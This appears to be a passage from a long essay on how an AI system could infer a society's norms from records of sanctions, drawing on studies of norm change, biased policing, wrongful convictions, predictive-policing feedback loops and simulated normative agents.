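| Flirting | −0.34 | 18% |

People still considered most of the behaviours they had judged inappropriate twenty years earlier to be inappropriate, and the overall shift towards permissiveness was only 0.03 points. An AI that learned from twenty-year-old records of what people frowned on would still be right about most of these behaviours, though a little too strict about crying and too relaxed about flirting. Because many of the changes went in the same direction nearly everywhere, it might be able to use newer records from one country to correct old ones from another.

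Eriksson and colleagues had only two dates to compare, so they could not tell whether norms had changed steadily or only recently. They also measured opinions about behaviour, not how often people punished it, so their results do not show whether sanctions changed at the same pace.

Norms can change much faster when circumstances do. In *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, Andrighetto, Szekely and colleagues (2024) used answers from 30,431 people in 43 countries, some collected from April to December 2019 and the rest from March to July 2020. For one question, respondents chose the situations in which people should wash their hands from a list of six that included coming home and shaking someone's hand. The average number chosen rose from 4.07 to 4.50, with increases in 41 of the 42 countries with usable data.

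Andrighetto and colleagues found no robust change in most other norms, although they had expected the threat of disease to make people stricter in general. *Evidence from 43 countries that disease leaves cultures unchanged in the short-term*, which used surveys from the same months, likewise found that hygiene norms strengthened while broad values such as individualism stayed stable. After a crisis, a learner should therefore discard only its older records on matters that the crisis affects.

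People also reported punishing inappropriate behaviour slightly less often than before, down from 3.00 to 2.96 on a five-point scale. The question covered misconduct in general, so the answers don't measure how often people rebuked others for not washing their hands. They do show that overall punishment can fall while one norm becomes much stronger. People may simply have been meeting less, and so had fewer chances to confront or gossip about anyone.

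Some conventions change abruptly. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018), 194 people played an online game in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two players saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates, who made up between 15% and 35% of the group and always used the same alternative name.

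In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the group, an average of only 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25% or more, most players switched. One successful group had just one more confederate than its unsuccessful counterpart.

Centola and colleagues explain this with a model in which players choose whichever name would have worked best in their recent encounters, roughly the last twelve. By chance, some players meet several confederates in a short time and switch names. If there are enough confederates, these players help convert others before switching back. The longer players' memories are, the larger the minority has to be. A learner that weights ten years of records equally has a very long memory, so it would be among the last to detect a change in convention.

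A record of near-universal compliance would have given that learner little warning of the switch, and the learner would have inferred the wrong name from the recorded penalties once the group had switched. But the players had no attachment to either name. Centola and colleagues say that 25% is not a universal threshold, and they expect that somewhat larger minorities would be needed where people favour the established convention.

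### A norm kept alive by a mistake about other people

Players in the naming game learned what others were doing every time they failed to match, but where people rarely reveal their opinions, pluralistic ignorance can keep a norm going after people stop supporting it. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, found such a case in Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly have the final say on whether their wives take a job. In a national survey of young married men in early 2018, only 4% had a wife working outside the home.

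Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in sessions of 30 people from the same area. In anonymous answers, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men could earn money by correctly guessing how many others in their session had agreed. About three quarters guessed too low, even though the average participant knew 15 of the other 29.

The researchers then told a random half of the men the true number. At the end, every participant chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching app. Of the men who had not heard the number, 23% chose the app. The share was 9 percentage points higher among those who had heard it, and the increase came from men who had underestimated the others' support.

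Three to five months later, the researchers telephoned the participants. In the group that had not learned the true number, 6% said that their wives had applied for a job outside the home and 1% that their wives had been to an interview. In the group that had learned it, the shares were 16% and 6%. The study was too small to establish whether more wives found work.

A separate experiment gave similar information to women. A survey company offered about 300 female job-seekers a choice between telephoning respondents from home and interviewing them in shopping malls for 20% more pay. Of those given no extra information, 18% chose the malls. The share was 15 points higher among those told that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home.

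Some men might have agreed with the statement only because it seemed the right answer to give a researcher. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues gave half of the national sample a list of opinions and asked only how many they agreed with. Only some of the lists included the statement about women's work, so the researchers could estimate support for it from the difference in the average count without learning what any individual thought. They estimated 80% support, almost the same as when they asked directly.

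The misunderstanding may also have been long-standing. In a nationally representative survey from 2010–2011, 79% of Saudi men aged 18 to 35 already supported women working outside the home.

Bursztyn and colleagues did not count sanctions, but there may have been few, since most couples obeyed the norm. A learner that looked at behaviour would have seen that hardly any wives worked outside the home, and might have inferred that most husbands objected. Anonymous questions revealed the husbands' own views, which neither sanctions nor behaviour could show. But the answers depend on the wording. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely reproduced the underestimate but found a markedly different pattern when it asked how women's work affects the family. Someone may think that women should be allowed to work and still believe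 that children suffer when their mothers do.

### Cannabis arrests and public opinion

Records on cannabis in the United States cover a longer period and include both opinion and punishment. The polling company Gallup has asked Americans since 1969 whether marijuana use should be legal, and 12% said yes that year. The table shows Gallup's results alongside the arrest figures that the FBI collects from police forces.

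| Year | Support for legal marijuana use (Gallup) | Marijuana arrests (FBI, approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 25% | 589,000 |
| 2005 | 36% | 787,000 |
| 2011 | 50% | 758,000 |
| 2025 | 64% | 218,000 |

Between 1995 and 2011, support for legalising marijuana doubled, yet annual arrests rose by more than a quarter. A learner that took arrests as a measure of disapproval would have inferred that Americans were becoming less tolerant of the drug. Arrests fell steeply only after states began to change the law, with voters in Colorado and Washington approving legalisation in 2012. Law360's *Legalizing Pot Leads To Fewer Arrests, Report Says* (2026) reports that arrest rates fell by an average of about 86% after legalisation in the 24 states that have legalised retail sales, according to an analysis of FBI data by the Marijuana Policy Project, which campaigns for legalisation.

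Pooling the years produces the same error as in the forum's ten-year file. NORML, another group that campaigns for legalisation, reports in *U.S. Marijuana Arrest Charts* that American police made 21,366,700 marijuana arrests from 1990 to 2025, an average of about 594,000 a year. That average is 2.7 times the number in 2025.

Restricting the file to the latest year would leave at least two problems. NORML's *Nearly 1 in 4 US Drug Arrests Are for Marijuana Possession* (2026) notes that the 2025 total is an underestimate because about 13% of law enforcement agencies did not report. The total also combines places with opposite rules. NORML's *60% of All US Marijuana Arrests Occurred in These 10 States* (2026) reports that ten states, including Texas, Georgia and Tennessee, accounted for 60% of the arrests. A learner that used the national figure would infer a moderately enforced ban, which would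 be wrong almost everywhere because some states enforce a ban and others have none.

Gallup's question measures support for legalization better than it measures disapproval of marijuana use, because someone can want the drug to be legal and still think that people should not use it. Comparing the polls with arrests therefore shows that arrests stopped reflecting what people wanted the law to be, but not how quickly the informal norm against using marijuana weakened.

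### Rules that almost everyone breaks

Police do not arrest everyone they could under an unpopular law, so a learner also has to consider whom they choose to arrest. In *Doesn't everybody jaywalk?*, Wylie and Gantman (2023) use the term "phantom rules" for written rules that people often break and authorities seldom enforce. Their examples include the laws against jaywalking, cycling on the pavement and, at the time, using marijuana. They suggest that people forget such rules until they want to punish someone for something else.

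American participants regarded these laws as different from others. In one experiment, 155 people rated breaches of phantom rules at 3.6 out of 7 on a combined measure of wrongness, blame and punishment, compared with 5.8 for offences such as drunk driving and using cocaine. The evidence that people see phantom rules as rarely enforced was weaker. When 96 participants sorted offences into those with and without negative consequences, they classed the selected phantom rules as having consequences 57% of the time.

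Widespread rule-breaking may weaken support for a rule. In six studies with 2,671 participants, Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues told people that either 20% or 80% of others did something (*People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*). Those who heard 80% came to think that others approved of it more and that it was more moral, although opinions about harmful acts changed less. A law that everyone ignores could therefore lose its moral support but remain in force for anyone who wants to use it.

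Wylie and Gantman tested whether people use rarely enforced rules to punish other conduct. In their experiment, 409 participants observed a game in which an "allocator" repeatedly divided five points with someone else and once broke a rule against offering fractions of a point. Participants knew that previous observers had usually ignored this rule. They could let the game stand and receive a larger payout, or invalidate it, which left the allocator with nothing. They invalidated it more often when the allocator had been selfish, which the rules allowed, than when the allocator had been generous. A log of these decisions would have listed every invalidation as a penalty for offering fractions.

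Another experiment used stories about real laws. In one, a man named Dylan uses marijuana in a park after either politely asking a stranger for the time or trying to provoke the stranger. Across these stories, the estimated chance that a participant wanted a police officer to approach the offender was 44% when he had only broken a phantom rule and 60% when he had also behaved badly. Participants even judged the minor offence itself more wrong if the offender had behaved badly beforehand.

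A few such decisions can dominate a record. Suppose 1,000 people smoke cannabis quietly in a park and another 50 smoke it while pestering strangers. If officers fine 10 of the quiet smokers and 25 of the others, 71% of the fines go to people who pestered strangers, although they make up less than 5% of the smokers. Yet every entry in the record lists the offence as cannabis use. To discover the real pattern, a learner would need a description of what else each person was doing and some idea of how many quiet smokers the officers ignored.

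The evidence that phantom rules are special in this respect is weaker. In a follow-up with 310 participants, bad behaviour did not increase the wish to punish reliably more for phantom rules than for serious offences. Participants already wanted to punish the serious offences so severely that their ratings had little room to rise. In a further experiment, a bystander criticised Dylan for provoking the stranger, and Dylan looked remorseful. Participants were somewhat less likely to want the police involved after this, which suggests that the provocation had been part of their reason. But they may have softened because of his remorse, or thought that the criticism covered the marijuana as well.

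None of the participants in these experiments were police officers on duty, so the results do not show how many real cannabis arrests begin with some other annoyance. In the experiments that used stories with pictures, the offenders were all white men, so those experiments could not test the influence of race, a major source of unequal drug enforcement in the United States.

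## Police, court and workplace records: wrongful and uneven punishment

Police databases, court files and personnel files record the decisions of people whose job is to enforce rules. Each entry is the result of several steps. Someone commits an act or is accused of one. A victim, a bystander or a patrolling officer notices and reports it, an official brings a charge, and a court or an employer imposes a penalty. Real offences can be missed or dropped at any step, and false allegations can still end in a penalty.

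### From an act to an entry

Suppose that a rule is broken 100 times in a year in each of two districts, but the police in the second district look harder for violations and are stricter with the people they catch.

| | First district | Second district |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 100 | 100 |
| Share that police detect | 10% | 40% |
| Share of detected violations that lead to punishment | 50% | 75% |
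| Punishments on record | 5 | 30 |

The second district is four times as likely to detect a violation and 1.5 times as likely to punish an offender it has caught, so it has six times as many records for the same conduct. A learner might conclude from the records that its residents break the rule six times as often, or that they disapprove of breaking it much more strongly. If the file also listed violations that police detected but did not punish, the learner could see the difference in punishment. It still could not see the larger difference in detection, because an undetected violation leaves no entry.

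Comparisons between offences suffer from the same distortion. Suppose a company's employees submit 200 late timesheets in a year and commit 200 acts of bullying. Software flags 95% of the late timesheets and managers issue warnings for 80% of those, so there are 152 warnings. Victims report 10% of the bullying and managers uphold a quarter of the complaints, so only 5 acts of bullying are punished. A learner that ranked norms by the number of sanctions would infer that late timesheets matter about thirty times as much as bullying. Taking the severity of penalties into account might correct this if bullies lost their jobs, but not if the records listed every case as "disciplinary action".

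Murder and drug possession differ in a similar way. *Race and Wrongful Convictions in the United States 2022* (Gross, Possley and colleagues, 2022) explains that a murder investigation starts when somebody reports a violent crime. Drug possession has no immediate victim and almost nobody reports it, so the police choose where to look and whom to search. The number of drug convictions therefore depends heavily on how hard the police look.

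Uneven enforcement is a source of error for someone estimating how often people break a rule, but it is part of the answer for someone studying which norms are enforced. If officers search only young men for cannabis, the norm they enforce applies only to young men, regardless of whom the statute covers. It would be a mistake to infer that residents endorse a rule limited to young men, or that an AI system should apply one.

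### How many convictions are false

The best estimate of how often courts punish the innocent covers only death sentences. In *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014) estimate that at least 4.1% of defendants sentenced to death in the United States are innocent, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8% to 5.2%.

Researchers studying wrongful convictions chose death sentences because hardly anyone re-examines other convictions. About 95% of American felony convictions come from plea bargains, in which the court hears no evidence, and few of these get any later review. Lawyers and judges keep reviewing a death sentence for as long as the prisoner might be executed. Even so, of the 7,482 people sentenced to death in the United States from 1973 to 2004, only 117, or 1.6%, were exonerated through proceedings that began by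 the end of 2004.

That share underestimates how many were innocent. Some prisoners had arrived only a year or two earlier. Courts and governors had moved more than a third of all the prisoners off death row, usually to life sentences. Once they left, the scrutiny mostly stopped, and their exoneration rate fell to about an eighth of the rate on death row.

Gross and colleagues therefore estimated how many people would have been exonerated if everyone had stayed on death row. They used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method that medical researchers use when patients leave a study early. If *n*ᵢ prisoners are on death row in period *i* and *d*ᵢ of them win exoneration, the estimated share is

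1 − Π(1 − *d*ᵢ / *n*ᵢ),

where Π means that the terms for all the periods are multiplied together. Suppose that 100 prisoners arrive at the same time. In the first year, courts exonerate 2 and give 48 others life sentences. In the second year, they exonerate 1 of the remaining 50. The simple share is 3%, but the estimator gives 1 − 0.98 × 0.98, or about 4%, because it assumes that the 48 would have won exoneration at the same rate if they had stayed.

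This assumption is questionable. Prisoners who went on to be executed were probably less likely than others to be innocent, which would make the estimate too high. But courts seem more willing to commute a sentence when they doubt the prisoner's guilt, which would make it too low. Gross and colleagues calculated that 4.1% would still be right even if none of the executed prisoners would have been exonerated, as long as those who received prison terms would have been 1.77 times as likely to be exonerated as the average prisoner. They find this plausible. They also treat everyone who spent more than 21.4 years on death row without being exonerated as guilty, which is another reason to think the true rate is higher. Some exonerated prisoners may have been guilty, but if a tenth were, the estimate would fall only to 3.7%.

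This figure is not a reliable estimate for burglary or fraud. Police and prosecutors may pursue a murder case on weaker evidence because someone has died, so the error rate could be higher for murder than for other crimes, but there are no comparable data to check this.

A wrongful conviction rate of 4% barely weakens the inference that a society forbids murder, because a jury that convicts the wrong person is still punishing what it believes to be murder. Such errors are more likely to mislead an AI that studies individual cases to learn what kind of conduct, or what kind of person, attracts punishment.

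### Random and concentrated mistakes

How misleading the false entries are depends mostly on who was wrongly punished. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people belong to a minority, and one in ten people in each group breaks a rule. The authorities punish half of the rule-breakers, along with 18 people who broke no rule.

| | Minority (100 people) | Everyone else (900 people) |
|---|---|---|
| People who broke the rule | 10 | 90 |
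| Correct punishments | 5 | 45 |
| Wrongful punishments if mistakes are random | 2 | 16 |
| Wrongful punishments if all mistakes fall on the minority | 18 | 0 |
| Share punished if mistakes are random | 7% | 6.8% |
| Share punished if all mistakes fall on the minority | 23% | 5% |

If the mistakes are random, the authorities punish 50% of rule-breakers and 2% of innocent people. Breaking the rule still makes punishment 25 times as likely, so the mistakes weaken the evidence for the norm without suggesting a different one. If the mistakes all fall on the minority, its members are more than four times as likely as other people to be punished. A learner with a list of the people punished, but no independent knowledge of what they did, might conclude that members of the minority break the rule more often. If the list didn't name the offences, the learner might even conclude that belonging to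 the minority was the offence.

Random mistakes can badly distort a record when the offence is rare. If 10 people out of 10,000 commit it, and the authorities catch half of them but also wrongly record 1% of the innocent as offenders, the record will contain about 100 false entries and 5 true ones. It would still reflect the right norm, even though almost everyone listed as breaking that norm would be innocent.

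American exonerations suggest that wrongful convictions fall disproportionately on Black people. According to the National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* (2025), 87 of the 147 people exonerated in 2024 (59%) were Black, and 115 were people of colour. The 2022 report on race by Gross and colleagues covers the first 3,200 exonerations since 1989, in which Black people made up 53% of those exonerated but 13.6% of the population.

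| Crime | Exonerations | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 1,167 | 55% | 32% |
| Sexual assault of an adult | 350 | 59% | 33% |
| Child sex abuse | 310 | 28% | 60% |
| Drug crimes | 554 | 69% | 16% |
| White-collar crimes | 77 | 10% | 79% |

Judging from these cases, an innocent Black American is about seven times as likely as an innocent white American to be convicted of a serious crime. A learner reading court files would instead need to know how likely a given conviction is to be wrong, and there the racial gap is smaller but still large. Black people convicted of murder are about 80% more likely to be innocent than other people convicted of murder, and Black prisoners serving time for sexual assault are more than three times as likely to be innocent as white prisoners serving time for the same crime. All these figures come from exonerations, so they would be wrong if innocent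 people of one race were more likely to be exonerated than those of another.

The causes vary by crime. In the sexual assault cases, the main cause was white victims misidentifying Black strangers. DNA testing before trial has since made that mistake much rarer, so older rape convictions are less reliable than recent ones, even though the norm against rape still holds. In the murder cases, much of the racial gap follows from the high homicide rate in Black communities, which puts more innocent Black people under suspicion. But police misconduct was also almost 50% more likely in the murder convictions of Black exonerees than in those of white exonerees.

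Some people are convicted of crimes that never happened. The Charles Smith Blog (2026) quotes the Registry's report on 2025, which lists 31 such cases among 97 exonerations. In Chicago, Sergeant Ronald Watts and his officers planted drugs and weapons on people, and courts have since cleared more than 200 of them. In Houston, scores of people pleaded guilty to possessing drugs before laboratory tests showed that they had none. An AI learning from such records could not tell them from records of real crimes, and a guilty plea would look like strong confirmation.

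Officials often caused the errors. According to an extract from the 2025 report in *Putting the spotlight on 'Official misconduct'* (Levy, 2026), 70 of the 97 cases involved official misconduct. In 55 of them, officials failed to share evidence pointing to innocence with the defence. The court files in those cases would therefore have lacked the evidence that an AI learning from them needed to doubt the verdicts.

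Corrections can also come very late. The Innocence Project's *7 Ways Racism Shapes Wrongful Convictions* (2026) describes the case of Tommy Lee Walker, a Black 19-year-old whom Dallas police arrested over the killing of a white woman in 1953. Ten witnesses said Walker had been with his girlfriend while she gave birth to their son. The police threatened him until he confessed, and Texas executed him in 1956. Dallas County declared him innocent in January 2026.

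### Punishing a bystander

Exonerations show who was wrongly punished, but they can't separate the effect of a victim's or defendant's ethnicity from everything else about a case, as an experiment can. In *Shifting Punishment onto Minorities*, Bauer, Cahlikova and colleagues (2023) studied whether members of Slovakia's majority would punish innocent people from the Roma minority for harm that someone else had done. In their "punishing the scapegoat game", a participant could punish a bystander unconnected with the harm.

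After someone had harmed a member of their own group, participants punished an innocent bystander more than twice as severely if the bystander was Roma as they did if the bystander belonged to the majority. They did not discriminate against Roma bystanders when nobody had been harmed. Bauer and colleagues suggest that a quarrel between individuals can grow into a conflict between groups in this way, drawing in a minority that did nothing to cause it.

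If someone had checked these participants for bias before learning from their punishments, those who treated the two groups equally in the calm condition might have passed, because the bias appeared only once their own side had a grievance. A learner would have to look separately at punishments that follow an injury to the punisher's group. Even then, a real record would list victims of scapegoating under whatever offence the punisher chose to name. The game was artificial and involved one minority in one country, so it does not show how many real punishments arise this way.

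### A real norm and false facts

The convictions of British sub-postmasters, who run local post office branches, involved both technical and human error. From 1999 the Post Office tracked the cash in each branch with Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu. Faults in the software could make money appear to be missing. By 2015, courts had convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offences in cases that relied on Horizon data. The Post Office had brought most of the prosecutions itself.

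In *Hamilton v Post Office Limited* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of these convictions. Parliament then overturned most of the others in England, Wales and Northern Ireland at once with the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024.

A learner trained on the Horizon cases would have correctly inferred that Britons disapprove of stealing from an employer, but it would have greatly overestimated how often sub-postmasters steal. It would also have learned to treat an unexplained shortfall on a computer screen as good evidence of theft, the mistake that produced the convictions. English courts at the time presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not, and sub-postmasters had little access to such evidence.

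The number of cases would have made the learner overconfident. The cases relied on the same software, and most were brought by the same prosecutor, so hundreds of convictions were closer to repeated punishments by one authority than to independent findings. Many defendants pleaded guilty to false accounting, often to avoid a theft charge, so their pleas were not an independent check either. A learner could have discovered the problem from the files only by knowing which system produced the evidence in each case and asking why so many people with clean records had apparently begun to steal after that system was introduced.

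### Different penalties for the same misconduct

Even when every fact in a file is true, the penalties may depend on who the offender is. In *When Harry Fired Sally* (2022), the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied American financial advisers. The industry is unusual in having a public register that lists each adviser's customer disputes, disciplinary actions and employers, so researchers can see the misconduct and the employer's response separately.

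After misconduct, female advisers were 20% more likely than male advisers to lose their jobs and 30% less likely to find new ones. Differences in their work, their productivity, the kind of misconduct or how often they reoffended did not explain the gap. The gap largely disappeared at firms with more female managers and executives.

A learner that had only the dismissals might infer that women's misconduct was worse. With both columns of the register, it could compare men and women who had done similar things and see that firms applied the norm more strictly to women. This comparison measures the difference in punishment after misconduct comes to light, which is the third row of the table for the two districts. It assumes that incidents with the same description were equally serious, and it cannot detect bias in the row above. If customers were quicker to complain about women, for instance,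 the total difference in treatment would be greater than the register shows.

### Cases that nobody examined

Researchers use the term "selective labels" for outcomes that are known only for cases someone chose to examine. For example, an employer learns how well people do a job only if it hires them. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) point out in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that a court learns whether prisoners reoffend only if it releases them. Exonerations are also selective labels. Excluding cases in which police planted the evidence, nearly all the mistaken drug convictions in the Registry's 2022 figures came from the county that includes Houston, where officials tested the alleged drugs after defendants had pleaded guilty. A county that threw its samples away would have no such exonerations, however many innocent people it had convicted.

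Suppose that 4% of the teenagers who enter a shop steal something, and so do 4% of the pensioners. A guard searches 500 teenagers and 50 pensioners. If the guard chose them at random, the log would list about 20 teenage thieves and 2 elderly ones, but the learner could divide by the number of searches and find a rate of 4% for both groups. Now suppose that the guard searches teenagers almost indiscriminately and finds 30 thieves, but searches only pensioners who are behaving very oddly and finds 20. The same calculation now gives 6% for teenagers and 40% for pensioners, instead of 4% for both. Dividing by the number of searches can't correct the record here because the people searched are not typical of their group.

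This can hide bias as well as create a false impression of it. The political scientists Dean Knox, Will Lowe and Jonathan Mummolo showed how in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (2020). To test whether police use force more readily against Black people, researchers often compare people whom officers have stopped. But if race also influences whom officers stop, the two racial groups in the records are not alike. In an invented example, officers observe 100 people of each race behaving in a seriously suspicious way and 100 of each race doing something trivial.

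| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Stops for serious suspicion | 100 | 100 |
| Officers use force in | 20 | 24 |
| Stops for trivial behaviour | 0 | 100 |
| Officers use force in | 0 | 10 |
| Force as a share of all stops | 20% | 17% |

Officers used force against 34 Black people and 20 white people who had behaved identically. Yet the records show a lower rate of force in stops of Black people, because officers had also made 100 trivial stops of Black people that seldom turned violent. An AI learning from these records might conclude that the police were gentler with Black people.

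Knox, Lowe and Mummolo reanalysed records of stops in New York City and found that the usual comparison can severely understate bias or hide it. They developed a correction that estimates the effect of race or, when the data cannot support a single number, sets upper and lower limits on it. The correction requires an outside estimate of how many stops of minority civilians would not have happened if those civilians had been white. It also assumes, among other things, that officers file a report whenever they use force and that they never stop a white person they would have ignored if that person had belonged to a minority. None of this can be checked using the stop records alone. The correction estimates how officers treat the people they encounter, but it cannot be used to learn what the people they ignored were doing.

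### Learning from lenient judges

When similar cases are assigned to different officials by chance, the officials' disagreements provide some of the missing outcomes. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022), by David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull, uses this idea to study judges in New York City, who released white defendants before trial more often than Black defendants. The gap might have reflected discrimination, or a difference between the groups in how likely defendants were to miss their court date or commit another offence. Nobody could compare these risks directly, because defendants held in jail had no chance to miss court or reoffend.

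Defendants in New York come before whichever judge is on duty, so lenient and strict judges see roughly the same mix of cases. Suppose that when a judge releases 70% of defendants, 15% of those released misbehave, and that this rate is 17% for a judge who releases 80% and 19% for a judge who releases 90%. The rate rises because more lenient judges release riskier people. Extending the line to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone gives 21%, an estimate of the average risk of all defendants, including those whom real judges jailed.

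Arnold, Dobbie and Hull estimated this average separately for Black and white defendants and used the estimates to adjust the comparison of release rates. They concluded that about two thirds of the gap in release rates came from judges treating defendants of equal risk differently. A learner that took bail decisions as evidence of how much danger New Yorkers will tolerate for the sake of liberty would therefore have found different answers for Black and white defendants.

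The method estimates average risk without an experiment that releases dangerous people. It assumes that cases are assigned to judges almost at random, that a judge affects misconduct only through the decision to release, and that the line continues in the same way beyond the most lenient real judge. It is most reliable where some judges release nearly everyone, because the line then has to be extended only a little. Any bias in the measure of misconduct also biases the estimate. If a new arrest counts as misconduct and police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, the method will overestimate the risk of Black defendants and so underestimate the discrimination against them.

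### When the record directs the police

A record of enforcement becomes much more misleading if the authorities use it to decide where to look next, as police forces do with predictive policing software. Ensign and colleagues analysed the effect with an urn model, a standard tool in probability theory.

The urn contains red balls for district A and black balls for district B. Each day, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back, and the city's only officer patrols the matching district. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The proportion of red balls is the system's estimate of the share of the city's crime that happens in district A. The model assumes that the officer discovers crime at its true rate in both districts, which is a favourable assumption about the police.

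Suppose first that the crime rates in A and B are equal. The system's counts never reveal this, because a few early discoveries in one district lead the officer to return there and make more. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run division of patrols is equally likely, from nearly all in A to nearly all in B. If the officer instead chose a district by tossing a fair coin, the counts would gradually converge.

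Now suppose that the officer has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in A and an 11% chance in B. If *x* is the share of black balls, the share of new balls that are black will on average be

0.11*x* / (0.11*x* + 0.10(1 − *x*)).

This is 52.4% when *x* is 50%, and 90.8% when *x* is 90%. It is always a little more than *x*, so the share of black balls keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run the officer patrols only B. A learner that read the final years of the log would find no enforcement in A, and might infer that A had no norm against conduct that police would have punished if they had been there.

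They also ran simulations with data from Oakland, California, that Kristian Lum and William Isaac had compiled for an earlier study. One neighbourhood had 609 incidents in the historical record and another had 7. Based on a public health survey, the estimated numbers of daily drug use incidents were 3.69 and 2.36. The first neighbourhood had 87 times as many records for about 1.6 times as much estimated drug use. In proportion to drug use, it should have received 61% of the patrols, but in the simulation it eventually received all of them.

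Reports from residents reduce the problem, since people can call the police from a district that no officer is visiting. In another Oakland comparison, the busiest neighbourhood should have received 57% of the patrols. The formula that Ensign and colleagues derive would give it about 60% if residents' reports and police discoveries counted equally. The error is modest, but the calculation assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate. Residents' reports also don't help with drug offences, which people rarely report.

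Ensign and colleagues propose discounting discoveries more heavily where the police visit more often. Suppose the officer makes 900 patrols in A and 100 in B, and discovers a crime on 10% of them. The log will contain 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. If the system randomly discards 90% of the entries from A and 10% of those from B, 9 remain from each, and the districts correctly appear alike. Weighting each entry in inverse proportion to the police presence would have the same effect without discarding data. In simulations with filtered data, both the urn and PredPol, a program that the Los Angeles police then used, came close to the true ratio, although PredPol's predictions remained noisy.

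The correction recovers the relative crime rates of different places. It assumes that someone has recorded where the police went, that they went everywhere at least occasionally, and that officers notice crime equally well wherever they are. If officers in A ignore what officers in B would write down, the correction does not remove that difference. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail if discoveries do not reflect true crime rates. They tested it only in simulations with two districts at a time.

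Forum moderators can be caught in the same kind of loop. If the software on the cooking forum sent moderators to the threads with the most past deletions, members who argued about bread might soon have long disciplinary records, while equally rude members in a quiet thread about soup had none.

### Counting offences without the police

Researchers can also find the missing violations by asking people about them. For the National Crime Victimization Survey, the United States government asks a sample of households about crimes they have suffered, including those they did not report to the police. In the example of the two districts, a good victim survey would find 100 violations in each. Dividing the recorded punishments by that number would show that 5% of violations lead to punishment in the first district and 30% in the second.

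A victim survey recovers offences that went unreported, but only those with a victim who can answer questions. It misses murder, drug possession and most offences against companies. It also depends on people remembering what happened, being willing to tell a stranger, and meaning the same thing by the same words. The last condition is a particular problem for a learner interested in norms. In a town where people regard a shove outside a bar as normal, few will mention it when asked about assaults. The survey would then find less violence because the norm against it was weaker.

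For offences without a victim, researchers can ask the offenders. The Oakland estimates of drug use are based on what people reported in a health survey. Such surveys don't depend on where the police patrol, but people may not answer honestly, and they probably lie most about conduct that carries the heaviest penalties or the most shame. If fear of arrest makes one group less candid than another, the survey will reproduce part of the bias in policing.

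Random inspection is the most direct way to correct selective labels. A company that read a random sample of its staff's expense claims would learn how common false claims were among all staff, including those no manager suspected. The estimate is reliable only if the inspections are accurate, and sometimes they aren't. Most of the mistaken drug convictions in Houston began with faulty roadside tests by police. Inspecting more people at random with those tests would have spread the errors more fairly but not removed them. Random inspection is also intrusive, and it can't be applied to conduct that leaves nothing to inspect, such as an insult in an empty corridor.

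Once a learner knows that one district punishes 5% of violations and the other 30%, it still has to find out why. Residents of the first district may not care much about the rule, or they may care a great deal but have too few police. These explanations imply different norms, but they would produce the same records, victim surveys and random inspection results. To choose between them, the learner would have to ask residents what they think of the rule and whether they want the police to enforce it.

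## AI agents learning hidden norms from sanctions

In a simulated community, researchers write the norm themselves, so they can measure how often an AI agent correctly infers it from the sanctions it observes. Nobody can check this with certainty in a real town, because nobody can be certain which norms the town enforces. Researchers call the ability to infer norms from sanctions and act on them normative competence.

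### Rules that protect nobody

In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) imagined an AI system that learns to make arrows by watching the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part of the arrow over a grill, and keep the finished arrows warm. On nine foraging trips, they carried 402 arrows and used nine, because they shot most of their game with a shotgun. A system that copied only what helps an arrow fly would break the community's norms by skipping the smoking of the feathers and making far fewer arrows.

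Hadfield-Menell and colleagues infer that these practices are norms largely because the Awá mock one man who makes much longer arrows with brightly coloured feathers. Bright feathers belong on the headbands and bracelets that men wear in religious rituals. But the man is also the only one who does not socialise with the rest of the village, so the others may mock him as much for that as for his feathers.

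They call an enforced rule silly if breaking it has no direct material effect on anyone else, as with a dress code, and important if it does, as with a speed limit. They stress that silly rules can mean a great deal to the people who follow them.

Such rules may survive because they let people see whether anyone is enforcing the rules. Suppose the forum for home cooks requires every recipe title to end with a full stop. Insults are rare, so a new member might wait months to see whether moderators act on them. But members often forget the full stop, and a newcomer who sees moderators correct this within the hour can guess that they would respond quickly to an insult too.

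Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this idea in simulated groups of 100 agents, some of which were punishers. In each interaction, the program paired two members, one as a potential victim and the other as a bystander. An outsider then broke a rule unless the bystander was a punisher. If the rule was important, the victim gained a point when the outsider complied and lost a point otherwise. Silly rules did not affect the victim's score. Members knew all the rules but not how many punishers there were. They could leave the group for good, and staying was worthwhile only if more than half of the members were punishers.

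Each member estimated the share of punishers as

*α* / (*α* + *β*),

where *α* counts the punishers it has met and *β* the non-punishers, each with a starting value that stands for earlier experience. A member that starts with 30 and 20 estimates 60%, and meeting one non-punisher lowers the estimate only to 59%. A member that starts with 1.2 and 0.8 also estimates 60%, but one non-punisher lowers its estimate to 40%. It may then leave a group that was worth staying in.

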